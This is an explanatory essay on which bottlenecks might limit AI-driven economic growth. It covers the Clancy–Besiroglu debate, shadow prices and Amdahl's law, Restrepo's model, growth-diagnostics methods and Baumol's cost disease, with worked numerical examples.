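# How to decide which bottlenecks would limit AI-driven growth

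## The dispute over bottlenecks to AI-driven growth

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much advanced AI would speed up economic growth, and much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. A bottleneck is anything that people expect to hold back output or progress while other things become plentiful, whether or not it actually would. Examples include a slow drug trial, a shortage of electricity, a licensing rule, and a patient who insists on a human doctor. People who expect modest growth name such obstacles, often many at a time, while people who expect fast growth reply that most of them would be overcome.

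A takeoff is a period in which AI makes technological progress or economic growth much faster than before. Explosive growth is a narrower term for growth in world output of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the modern rate. At 30% a year, output doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Davidson (2021) used the 30% threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened it slightly by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

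Historical growth rates support two different forecasts. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet did not visibly change that trend. But Davidson notes that annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extrapolating the US trend gives 2% growth until 2100, while extrapolating the longer record gives 30% within a few decades. Davidson gives some weight to both, but more to the recent record when forecasting the near future, because its data are better. Deciding between the two forecasts with more confidence requires explaining why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up.

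### Why growth might accelerate

Growth economists model an economy as turning inputs into output. Output is everything people produce in a year, which GDP measures. The main inputs are labour (workers), capital (machines, buildings, computers) and ideas. Unlike a worker or a machine, the same idea can be used by any number of people at once. A second factory with the same machines and staff as the first will produce about as much, so two factories make about twice the goods. But doubling all the workers and capital in an economy also adds researchers, whose ideas make every factory better, so output more than doubles.

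On Davidson's account, for most of history more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Higher output no longer led to a larger population, so investment could add machines but not workers.

AI that does the work of employees and researchers would restore the feedback loop. More output would fund more chips, which would run more AI workers, some of whom would do research. Davidson found that ordinary growth models, built to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century, typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively.

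Erdil and Besiroglu show that the result can hold even with no new ideas. They estimate that the hardware and electricity for one AI worker would cost around $15,000 if it needs about as much computation as a human brain. At that price, the number of AI workers could grow fast enough for 30% growth if the economy invested about a fifth of its output, a share Western countries have invested before. But with an estimate of the brain's computation ten times as high, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used, and they then rely on their expectation that hardware will get cheaper.

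All of this assumes that AI replaces labour. Bottleneck arguments start from the possibility that it does so in many tasks but not in others, where a task is one of the many steps in making something. The effect then depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. Two things are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as more trucks can make up for fewer trains, and complements if it does not. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, describes an imaginary economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes the writing a hundred times faster but does not speed up construction. More think-pieces can't make up for a shortage of buildings, so the economy might only double in size.

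Economists call tasks that are complements "weak links". Timothy Taylor explains them with a car in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Some of a car's parts could probably stand 300 miles an hour, but the car can go only as fast as its weakest parts allow. Taylor edits the journal that published a recent essay on the subject by the growth economist Charles Jones, whose own example is the desktop computer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones observes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones nevertheless thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. The weak links delay the large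 gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of those tasks.

### The exchange between Clancy and Besiroglu

*The Great Inflection?*, a debate that the magazine *Asterisk* published in June 2023, shows the trouble with arguing about bottlenecks most clearly. The debaters are Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, who also co-wrote the paper with Erdil and was then associate director of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. Both suppose an AI that can do most or all of the tasks people now do, including running companies and designing experiments. They define explosive growth as ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, or about 20% a year, a slightly lower bar than Davidson's 30%. Besiroglu gives it a 65% chance, while Clancy gives it 10 to 20%, mostly near the bottom of the range. Clancy points out that a decade at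 20% would fit in about ninety years of progress at the usual pace, and that ninety years was enough to get from covered wagons to rockets.

Clancy begins with a simplified story about invention from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In it, inventors must complete an enormous number of tasks to deliver 2% growth, and they can't skip any. If machines take over half the tasks and do them instantly, progress still takes time because people have to do the other half. But the displaced workers can retrain to help with those, so each remaining task has twice the staff and takes half the time.

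If machines take over only 1% of research tasks each year, they free 1% more staff for the rest. If invention also gets harder, so that each task needs 1% more hours every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. In this scenario, constant automation is compatible with a century of steady growth. Only much faster automation, or the automation of every task, would change the growth rate.

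Besiroglu accepts that bottlenecks would limit growth but disputes how much. If AI could do 75% of tasks, it might take ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling all human inputs. But digital workers are computations on chips, and Besiroglu expects their number to grow at least that much. Output could then rise by a factor of ten or a hundred while humans still did a quarter of all tasks. Growth would be explosive if this happened over a few decades, and avoiding that would require automation to take something like a century. Besiroglu also argues that investors would try to automate the bottleneck tasks because doing so would be profitable. Clancy replies that investors have always had that incentive, yet the growth rate in the United States has not changed since 1900, even though the country now spends far more on research. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines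 each took over a small part of the work and needed expensive changes around them, whereas one general AI system could take over many tasks at once.

At this point Clancy produces the list. There will be "a billion little bottlenecks" that keep slowing the rate at which AI takes over tasks, and the examples fall into roughly seven kinds:

- **Physical work.** Most jobs involve doing things in the physical world, and nobody can take good enough robots for granted.
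- **Materials.** Some industries may run short of a raw material, perhaps rare earth metals.
- **Data.** Many jobs leave no record that a machine could train on, so an AI might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice.
- **Time.** Crops have to grow and diseases have to progress before anyone can see whether a treatment works. Audiences have only so many hours for films.
- **Preference for humans.** People still go to concerts when they could hear the best performances ever recorded at home, and they may insist on human politicians and judges.
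- **Licences and permits.** New drugs need clinical trials, new buildings need planning permission, and everyone from lawyers to cosmetologists needs a licence.
- **Zero-sum uses.** Rival advertisers or political parties may each buy more AI and simply cancel one another out.

Clancy suspects that many more items are missing, because people who do not work "in the weeds" of an industry rarely notice which details matter.

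Besiroglu responds to each proposed bottleneck in turn, arguing that the cost of training a given AI model falls by about 60% a year, so restrictions on training would soon require surveillance of hobbyists. The money at stake would also give governments strong reasons to relax their rules. Besiroglu adds that engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and that simulations could replace some experiments altogether. For materials, Besiroglu wants proof that the resource is vital, hard to replace and hard to get more of. Clancy answers that the bottlenecks add up, so no single one has to stop explosive growth, and that most of these rebuttals are guesses about what a very powerful AI could do. Neither changes position much. Besiroglu closes by suggesting that any probability between 25% and 75% would be reasonable, but Clancy's estimate is still outside that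 range.

### The dispute in 2026

Three years of rapid progress in AI have not settled the dispute over bottlenecks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of weak links to decades of American data and used it to project growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to the paper by forecasting growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the paper's fastest scenario for that year.

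Theorists also disagree. The literature survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with one by Davidson and colleagues, in which runaway growth can occur despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. The disagreement comes partly from what each model leaves out. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that nothing about the Jones–Tonetti model is particularly "AI". New ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks, whereas one would expect researchers to target the tasks that hold up the others. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

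The two camps disagree about more than how good AI will get. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI industry and policy experts, and forecasters with strong track records to predict the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how quickly it would arrive. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5% a year.

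Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the economists' written reasons, which resemble an updated version of Clancy's list: human labour is the bottleneck in some sectors, earlier technologies took decades to bring economic benefits, and power plants and data centres take years to build. These are opinions, and the economists were far from sure of them. Their 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%, and even 7% is far below explosive growth.

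### Two complaints

People who expect explosive growth complain that sceptics can always name another bottleneck. If the point about rare earths is answered, sceptics can turn to licences, then apprenticeships, then obstacles nobody has named yet. Clancy partly concedes this in the debate, calling the list frustrating to reply to, but considers it just as likely that solutions to old problems will lead to new ones. Erdil and Besiroglu also object that many of the arguments "lack quantitative specificity". They weigh nine counterarguments, find none decisive, and put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even. Critics say that land or physical limits will stop growth, but don't say at what rate. The rate matters because a bottleneck that caps growth at 40% a year would still allow explosive growth, while one that caps it at 4% would not.

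Sceptics argue that the world contains obstacles outsiders cannot foresee, so a forecaster who demands to hear each one in advance will repeatedly be wrong. Ramani and Wang say that in their own jobs they constantly meet questions with no good answer on the internet or in books, because the experts who know the answer never wrote it down. They also cite a count of 31 predictions about self-driving cars made since 1960 by industry insiders, who knew the work in detail. All 27 predictions that had come due by 2023 were wrong. The count is better evidence for delay than for permanent obstruction, since a technology can still arrive after its predicted date. But delay matters when the claim is about growth per year, because the same total gain spread over eighty years instead of ten would not be explosive growth.

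Both complaints seem largely right, but neither helps anyone tell a good entry on the list from a bad one. That takes more specific questions about each entry. For rare earths, the first question is whether a larger supply, with everything else unchanged, would raise output at all, or whether factories would run short of something else first. If it would raise output, the next question is how much the shortage reduces growth, for example from 30% to 28% or from 30% to 3%. A third question is how the entry combines with others on the list, such as whether a metal shortage and a slow factory permit add up to a longer delay or simply overlap. Finally, if nobody knows whether AI could find a replacement for the metal, does the burden of proof fall on the person who says it could or the person who says it couldn't?

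## What it means for a constraint to bind, and how to tell

Suppose a bakery's oven can bake 100 loaves an hour, but the bakery has only enough flour for 80. A second oven would add no bread, while flour for one more loaf would add one loaf. Flour is the binding constraint, meaning that easing it alone would raise output now. Economists measure how tightly a constraint binds by its shadow price, the gain in output from easing it by one unit. Oven space has a shadow price of zero here because the bakery already has more than it can use.

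The oven is still essential, since the bakery could make nothing without it. A scarce input doesn't necessarily bind either. The town may have only one pastry chef, but a second would add nothing if nobody orders pastries. A high market price can also mislead. Saffron costs far more per gram than flour, yet a 10% larger supply would barely help a bakery that uses a pinch a week. Comparing two constraints fairly therefore requires a common unit, such as the gain from 1% more of each. A rare metal could pass Besiroglu's test of being vital, hard to replace and hard to get more of, and still not bind if factories already had as much as they could use.

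A shadow price applies only to small changes. Once the bakery has flour for 120 loaves, the oven becomes the limit, so more flour is worth nothing and a bigger oven is worth a lot. Multiplying the value of the first extra bag of flour by a thousand would therefore badly overestimate the gain from a thousand bags. Most real businesses can also partly substitute one input for another, so a little more of almost anything helps a little. In that case almost every constraint binds, and it is more useful to ask which has the largest shadow price.

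### Ceilings, growth limits and delays

People use "bottleneck" to mean a ceiling on output, a limit on how fast output can grow, or a delay before it starts growing. The differences matter for explosive growth. If output could never exceed ten times today's level, it could still grow by 30% a year for almost nine years. If every product needed a fixed amount of electricity, and the electricity supply grew by 5% a year, output would have no ceiling but couldn't keep growing faster than 5% a year. If the first robot factories took five years to build, explosive growth might come five years later but be just as fast.

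Economists can agree that a constraint binds and still disagree about which of these effects it has. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) describes such a disagreement about schooling. In models that build on Robert Solow's work, a better-educated workforce raises income to a higher level, and growth speeds up only until income reaches that level. In Paul Romer's model, everyone can benefit from knowledge that one person produces, so education that leads to new knowledge can raise the growth rate for much longer.

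A drug that takes three years to discover, six to test and one to approve reaches patients after ten years. If AI made discovery instant, the total would fall to seven years, so development would be only 1.43 times as fast (10 ÷ 7). Making discovery merely ten times faster would achieve nearly as much, a total of 7.3 years. Going further requires shortening the other stages:

| Discovery (years) | Testing (years) | Approval (years) | Total (years) | Speed compared with the start |
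|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 |

At first, approval takes one year out of ten, so abolishing it would make development only 1.11 times as fast. Once discovery is instant and testing takes six months, that same year is two-thirds of the total, and abolishing approval would make development three times as fast.

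Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share. If a fraction p of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For instant discovery, p is 0.3 and p/s shrinks to zero, which leaves 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The law holds the other stages fixed, so the gain would be larger if AI also found better drugs that needed shorter trials.

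Unlike the bakery, a sequence of stages can have several constraints that bind at once. All three stages bind here because saving a month on any of them gets the drug to patients a month earlier. Testing matters most at first because it has the most months to save.

Whether a seven-year wait delays growth or limits it depends on whether projects can run in parallel. If companies can test a thousand drugs side by side, a thousand instantly discovered drugs would all arrive after a single seven-year delay. But if researchers need the results from one drug before they can design the next, each round takes seven years, and the wait permanently limits the rate of progress. Besiroglu's proposal to launch a hundred rocket designs at once likewise works best when no design depends on what engineers learned from another.

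### Restrepo's bottleneck work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo defines "bottleneck" precisely for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Having AGI means knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, the computations that the economy's chips can perform. In the model, people or computers can do each kind of work, and how much of each kind they do determines output.

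Work is "bottleneck" work if output can grow without bound only if the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without bound. It is "supplementary" if output can grow without bound while both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests that producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science are probably bottleneck work. Hospitality, design, literature, judging court cases and academic economics may be supplementary.

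These definitions concern the long run, so growing food is bottleneck work even in a country that has a food surplus today. They also include work that doesn't put a hard ceiling on output. Even if output could grow forever with a fixed number of nurses, nursing would still be bottleneck work if the value of an extra hour of it rose without limit.

Restrepo proves that computers eventually do all bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Suppose only people do some bottleneck task. The number of people is fixed, so as compute and output grow, the value of an extra hour of the task rises without limit. The compute needed to do it has a finite cost, so using computers eventually becomes cheaper than using people. Supplementary work may never reach that point, because its value stays bounded.

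Automating every bottleneck task removes the ceiling on output, and the growth of compute becomes the limit. An hour of human work is then worth at most the compute it saves, and output grows as fast as compute. If computers also do the research, output grows faster than compute, at g × (1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With illustrative values of 20% a year for g and 2 for β, output would grow by 30% a year. Restrepo stresses that growth settles at a steady rate rather than running away, but a steady 30% would still count as explosive growth by Davidson's threshold.

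The proof rests on strong assumptions. Every kind of work, including physical work and therapy, must be possible with a finite amount of compute. Compute must keep growing without bound. Doubling the amount of every kind of work must double output, and the economy must divide compute and labour among tasks efficiently.

In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of these. They argue that no amount of compute could replace an athlete, because human struggle is part of what makes sport valuable. Doubling labour and compute might not double output if the supply of rare earth minerals stayed the same. Consumers also want different things as they get richer, so an economy that just made more of everything would not satisfy them.

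The athletes are probably the least serious problem. Thompson and colleagues themselves show that AI need not automate everything, only a set of tasks large enough for output to grow without bound. Humans could remain the athletes without holding back the rest of the economy. The minerals are harder to dismiss, because Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy but doesn't model how.

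A proof about what happens "eventually" doesn't rule out a long delay. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. According to the analysis, employing people for some of these tasks would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, although someone has to pay for it.

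Restrepo describes two ways the transition could go. If compute binds, firms know how to automate a task but wait until they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and wages adjust gradually. If algorithms bind, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Workers whose skills are still hard to automate may then earn a large premium, which they lose abruptly when the last of their tasks is automated. Wages could therefore help show which constraint was binding during the transition.

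### Four tests for a binding constraint

In *Growth Diagnostics*, the development economists Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) complained that governments in poor countries were given long lists of recommended reforms, many of which did not address whatever was holding back growth. They proposed looking for the most binding constraints and dealing with those first.

Fixing whatever looks worst may do little for growth. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax, because its businesses see little worth investing in. Reforms can also have harmful side effects. Suppose a country protects both its steel industry and its carmakers from imports, and so already makes too many cars. Cutting the steel tariff would make cars cheaper to build and encourage carmakers to make even more, which could leave the country worse off. Such effects are very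 hard to predict, so Hausmann and colleagues recommend reforms whose direct benefit is large enough that side effects are unlikely to cancel it.

To find the binding constraints, an analyst first asks why investment is low. Investments may earn too little, investors may be unable to keep what they earn, or borrowing may cost too much. Each answer leads to narrower questions. If investments earn too little, for instance, the cause may be bad roads or a shortage of skilled workers.

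Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, a guide they call a "Mindbook", added four tests for whether a suspected constraint binds. Santos and Hani apply them to education:

1. The shadow price should be high. If a shortage of skilled workers is holding back the economy, employers should pay a large premium for skill.
2. Output should move when the constraint moves. In the poor Mexican state of Chiapas, the schooling gap with the rest of the country fell from 3.2 years for people born in 1965 to 2.2 years for those born in 1987. But between 1990 and 2010, wages in Chiapas fell further behind, by 35% in agriculture and 18% in manufacturing. Schooling was probably not the main constraint.
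3. People should be trying to get around the constraint, for example by training their own staff or hiring abroad.
4. Those who need little of the scarce thing should do best. Deserts have camels but no hippos, which suggests that water is scarce there. In South Africa, industries that need more skilled workers tend to export less, which suggests that skill is scarce.

Any one of these signs can mislead. Thailand's economy took off as schooling expanded, but Japanese companies were also moving factories there at the time. In Ecuador, 74% of firms gave workers formal training in 2017, one of the highest shares in the world. That training looks like an attempt to get around a skill shortage, yet fewer than 5% of firms called a poorly educated workforce a major obstacle.

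Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, explains that combining such evidence follows Bayesian logic, which starts from how common a constraint is and updates on the symptoms. Suppose that expensive finance holds back 30% of comparable countries. If 90% of those countries have high interest rates, but so do 20% of the others, then a country with high interest rates has about a 66% chance of being held back by finance. That is more than double the initial 30%, but still leaves about a one-in-three chance that finance is not the constraint. In practice, analysts rarely calculate these probabilities.

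### Brazil and El Salvador

Hausmann and colleagues' comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows the approach at its best. It appeared before the Mindbook but relies on the same kinds of evidence, mainly prices and what happened when a constraint eased. Both countries had made major reforms in the 1990s and were still growing slowly. Both saved and invested little, and both had poorly educated workers. Someone listing their weaknesses might have recommended more saving and more schooling to each, but the evidence on prices was very different:

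| Evidence | Brazil | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rates on loans in 2001 | Highest of 16 Latin American countries | Lowest of the 16 |
| Banks' net interest margin | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| Foreign borrowing | Debt at 460% of exports in 1998, with lenders demanding a large premium | Debt below 30% of GDP, with an investment-grade credit rating |
| Effect of more money from abroad | Growth picked up | Domestic saving fell by almost as much, and investment did not rise |
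| Financial return to schooling | Among the highest in Latin America | Below the regional average |

Brazil had more promising investments than money to fund them. Lower taxes or better infrastructure would have made investment more attractive, but without more savings the extra demand for loans would mostly have pushed up interest rates. El Salvador had money to lend but too few profitable uses for it. More schooling there would mainly have lowered the pay of educated workers.

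Brazil's case also shows why a binding constraint need not limit long-run growth. Foreign lenders limited how much Brazil could borrow. Raising that limit would have sped up growth, but only until the country reached the new limit. Hausmann and colleagues therefore looked for ways to raise domestic saving, such as cutting government spending on pensions.

There is strong evidence that a shortage of savings was not holding back El Salvador, but weaker evidence for what was. Hausmann and colleagues ruled out taxes, economic instability, corruption, infrastructure and labour laws in turn, and settled on a shortage of new business ideas to replace cotton, coffee and sugar, which were all in trouble. This diagnosis is plausible, but it depends partly on their having ruled out everything else correctly. Their conclusion about Brazil was also contested. They thought improving the investment climate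 there would do little, but a 2002 World Bank report had recommended it.

### Constraints that have no visible price

The Dominican Republic grew fast for about a decade after modest reforms in the early 1990s, thanks to tourism, export factories and money sent home by emigrants. Resorts could provide their own security and the factories had special rules, so weak public institutions did not hold them back much. A banking crisis ended the boom in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that the shadow price of better institutions had risen as the economy grew. An analyst measuring it in 1992 would have found little reason to worry about institutions.

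Similarly, the importance of approval in the drug example becomes clear only after testing gets shorter. Lippolis notes that growth diagnostics cannot predict which constraints will bind later, and doubts that any method can. Today's prices are therefore limited evidence about a takeoff, since an input with no shadow price now might have one in an economy ten times larger. But the same evidence gives sceptics no reason to assume that the next constraint will be severe.

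Laws can also make a shadow price hard to observe. A government may subsidise electricity so heavily that it looks cheap, even though factories lose power for hours every day. Santos and Hani warn that market prices in such cases are a poor measure of real scarcity, so analysts have to estimate what businesses would pay. This is even harder under a complete ban, because there may be no legal sales to base an estimate on.

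Panama had a less severe restriction, which capped foreign workers at 10% of a firm's staff. The government let firms in a special economic zone exceed the cap, and 251 firms joined the zone in about ten years. Foreign workers in Panama earned 47% more than comparable Panamanians in 2010, a sign that their skills were still scarce. If Panama had banned foreign workers altogether, analysts could not have measured that premium and would have had to look for other signs, such as companies moving abroad or a jump in investment after the ban ended. The tests are therefore easier to apply to electricity and chips, which have market prices, than to the time an experiment takes or a rule about who may practise medicine.

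Testing constraints one at a time can also wrongly suggest that nothing limits output, when in fact two constraints bind together. Suppose the bakery had exactly enough oven space and flour for 80 loaves. Adding only flour or only oven space would not raise output, so each would have a shadow price of zero, but adding both would raise it.

### Criticism of growth diagnostics

Economists who use growth diagnostics disagree about how much it narrows the list of possible constraints. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, an Asian Development Bank blog post, objects that the method seldom yields priorities, because almost any problem can look like a major constraint in some context and nearly every developing country has bad infrastructure, too few skilled workers and poor governance. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, report that after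 more than a decade of practice, a shortage of finance is often especially hard to disprove.

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, has used the four tests to help decide what to fund. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* requires evidence of both low supply and strong demand, because a country with few loans may simply have few businesses that want to borrow. MCC considers a constraint binding only if the evidence is clear and consistent, and it usually finds two or three.

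MCC's results give Mercer-Blackman's objection some support. A summary of 30 analyses lists governance as a binding constraint in 20, transport in 16 and energy in 14. These may be the most common constraints in poor countries, but most people would have guessed them without any tests. Finance appears in only two, though, so MCC's analysts apparently do rule it out.

*Diagnostics before Prescription* (Rodrik 2010) argues that the evidence will rarely settle which constraint binds, but can often make a long list much shorter. Rodrik teaches World Bank economists, who discuss South Africa as an exercise. Every year they quickly dismiss common explanations, such as poor governance and bad infrastructure, and concentrate on a few problems such as the high cost of labour. This shows that the method can produce agreement, but agreement in a class led by one of the method's inventors is weak evidence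 that the answer is right.

Lippolis reviews several more technical criticisms, including one from Felipe and Usui. They object that the method treats higher investment as the key to growth, although earlier research by two of its inventors found that growth often accelerates without a rise in investment. An economy may instead grow by using its existing investment better. This objection is a problem for the questions about investment, but much less of one for the four tests, because an analyst can apply them directly to output.

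Aghion and Durlauf argue that the method cannot handle cases where both supply and demand are missing. Engineers may avoid a town because it has no factories, while firms don't build factories there because it has no engineers. Engineers' wages would not show the shortage, since nobody is hiring. Rodriguez asks why governments should fix one constraint completely instead of easing two by half. The method's inventors seem to accept this point in practice, since their country reports often recommend working on several constraints at once.

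Avinash Dixit argues that researchers should diagnose constraints by working out how often each one occurs and what symptoms it produces, instead of using a decision tree. Similarly, a doctor can interpret a fever only by knowing how common each disease is and how often it causes one. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner agreed that Dixit's approach would be better in theory, but kept the tree because it is easier to follow. Anyone diagnosing a future AI economy has even less evidence to use. No economy has yet automated most of its work, so initial estimates of how common each constraint is have to come from earlier technologies.

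## Baumol's argument that slow sectors hold back the whole economy

In the drug example, approval became the main delay only after testing got faster. The economist William Baumol described a similar pattern for a whole economy in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). As some sectors improve, the ones that don't take up a growing share of workers and spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still needs four players, but concert halls must pay them far more than in 1800 because musicians could now earn modern wages in other jobs.

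The argument has three premises:

1. Productivity grows faster in some sectors than in others. Factories make more per worker every year, while a nurse can look after about as many patients as before.
2. Wages rise together across sectors, because workers would otherwise leave the slow sector for better-paid jobs.
3. People still want the slow sector's output when it becomes relatively expensive, and they don't cut back enough to offset the higher price.

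The first two premises make the slow sector's output more expensive relative to everything else. With the third, that sector also takes a growing share of spending. The economy's growth rate is the average of each sector's growth rate, weighted by spending, so it moves towards the slow sector's rate.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half making goods and half providing care. At first, each worker produces one unit a year. Productivity then rises by 3% a year in goods and not at all in care. People always want one unit of care with each unit of goods, which is the strictest form of Baumol's third premise.

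| Year | Output per goods worker | Workers making goods | Workers providing care | Units of each produced | Growth in output per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 2.1 | 32.3 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 0.95% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 18.6 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 0.54% |
| 75 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 0.29% |
| 100 | 19.2 | 4.9 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 0.14% |

After a century, goods workers are 19 times as productive, and a unit of care costs 19 times as much as a unit of goods. But output has less than doubled, and it can never exceed 100 units of each. If care also improved by 1% a year, growth would slow toward 1% a year instead of toward zero.

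The result depends heavily on how willing people are to replace care with goods. If they always spent half their income on goods and half on care, 50 workers would stay in each sector and growth would stay at about 1.5% a year. If they readily gave up care for cheap goods, spending would shift towards goods and growth would rise towards 3%.

### How well the premises hold

Strong evidence shows that productivity grows unevenly across industries. Economists measure it with total factor productivity, which grows when output rises by more than extra labour and capital can explain. Jones and Tonetti report that it grew by 12.8% a year in American computer and electronics manufacturing between 1987 and 2017, but by only 1.7% in retail and in car manufacturing.

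Pay can also rise in jobs that machines only partly take over. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because the job involves more than reading scans. The wage premise explains why care becomes expensive, but growth would slow even without it. If nobody in the example could change jobs, care would stay at 50 units, extra goods would be useless, and growth would stop at once.

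Spending has shifted roughly as Baumol's third premise implies. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Wiblin points out that better farming made a big difference in 1800, when people spent most of their income on food, but makes much less difference now. Healthcare and education, where productivity has risen slowly, have become far more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Part of the shift in spending may instead have happened because people tend to want more healthcare as they get richer.

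Baumol's premises fit history better than his conclusion does. Spending has long been shifting towards slow sectors, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. One explanation is that slow work doesn't always stay slow. For example, farm workers threshed grain by hand until combine harvesters each replaced dozens of them.

### From sectors to tasks, and from goods to research

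*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this reasoning to tasks instead of sectors. It treats AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation. Machines do the fast-improving tasks and people do the rest, but the division of tasks between them changes over time.

When a task is automated, the workers who used to do it can help with the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more labour. But the existing machines now have to cover more tasks, so each automated task gets less capital. As machines improve, automated tasks also become cheaper and take a smaller share of spending, as food did. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later showed that automation raises the share of income that goes to capital while better machines lower it, and that these effects can balance, so growth can stay steady for a long time even as machines keep taking over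 more work.

Invention also consists of tasks, so research can have its own cost disease. A laboratory with instant data analysis still has to wait for someone to run the experiment. Clancy used a simplified version of this model in the debate with Besiroglu, in which automating 1% of research tasks a year only just offset invention getting 1% harder. Aghion and colleagues nevertheless found that growth could explode if AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas.

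The two-sector example shows why automating most tasks is different from automating all of them. If AI made goods free in year zero, all 100 workers could provide care. Output would double from 50 to 100 and then stop growing. If AI could provide care as well, the number of workers would no longer limit output, and the feedback loop that Davidson describes could restart.

### What automation contributed to past growth

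Jones and Tonetti estimated how much American growth has depended on moving tasks from people to machines. Their paper is preliminary, and its numbers have changed with each revision. The accounting results below come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026. A July post by Bayesian Investor quotes different figures, so the paper has evidently changed since then.

In the model, a sector's output requires many tasks, all of them essential. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which makes the tasks strong complements. Either people or machines can do each task:

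output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × workers)

Firms give a task to machines as soon as that becomes cheaper. At that moment the two methods cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to growth. The gain comes later, because machines keep getting better at the task much faster than people would have. Productivity growth is therefore the sum of two parts:

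productivity growth = general improvement + (capital's share of income × machines' lead)

General improvement is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus gains from any other source. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people.

In American private business, labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023 on Jones and Tonetti's measure. Each year machines took over 1.7% of the tasks people still did, which let workers concentrate on the rest. This added 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points, to annual growth. That leaves about −0.1% a year for general improvement, so people barely got better at their own tasks unless something else was getting worse. Total productivity still grew by 1.2% a year, and capital received 35% of income on average, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

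This calculation assumes that the next tasks to be automated use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, which holds that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Arithmetic, for example, took a lot of labour because people are slow at it, and it was an early candidate for automation. If the assumption holds, general improvement was at most −0.1%, and the machines' lead was at least 3.6 points.

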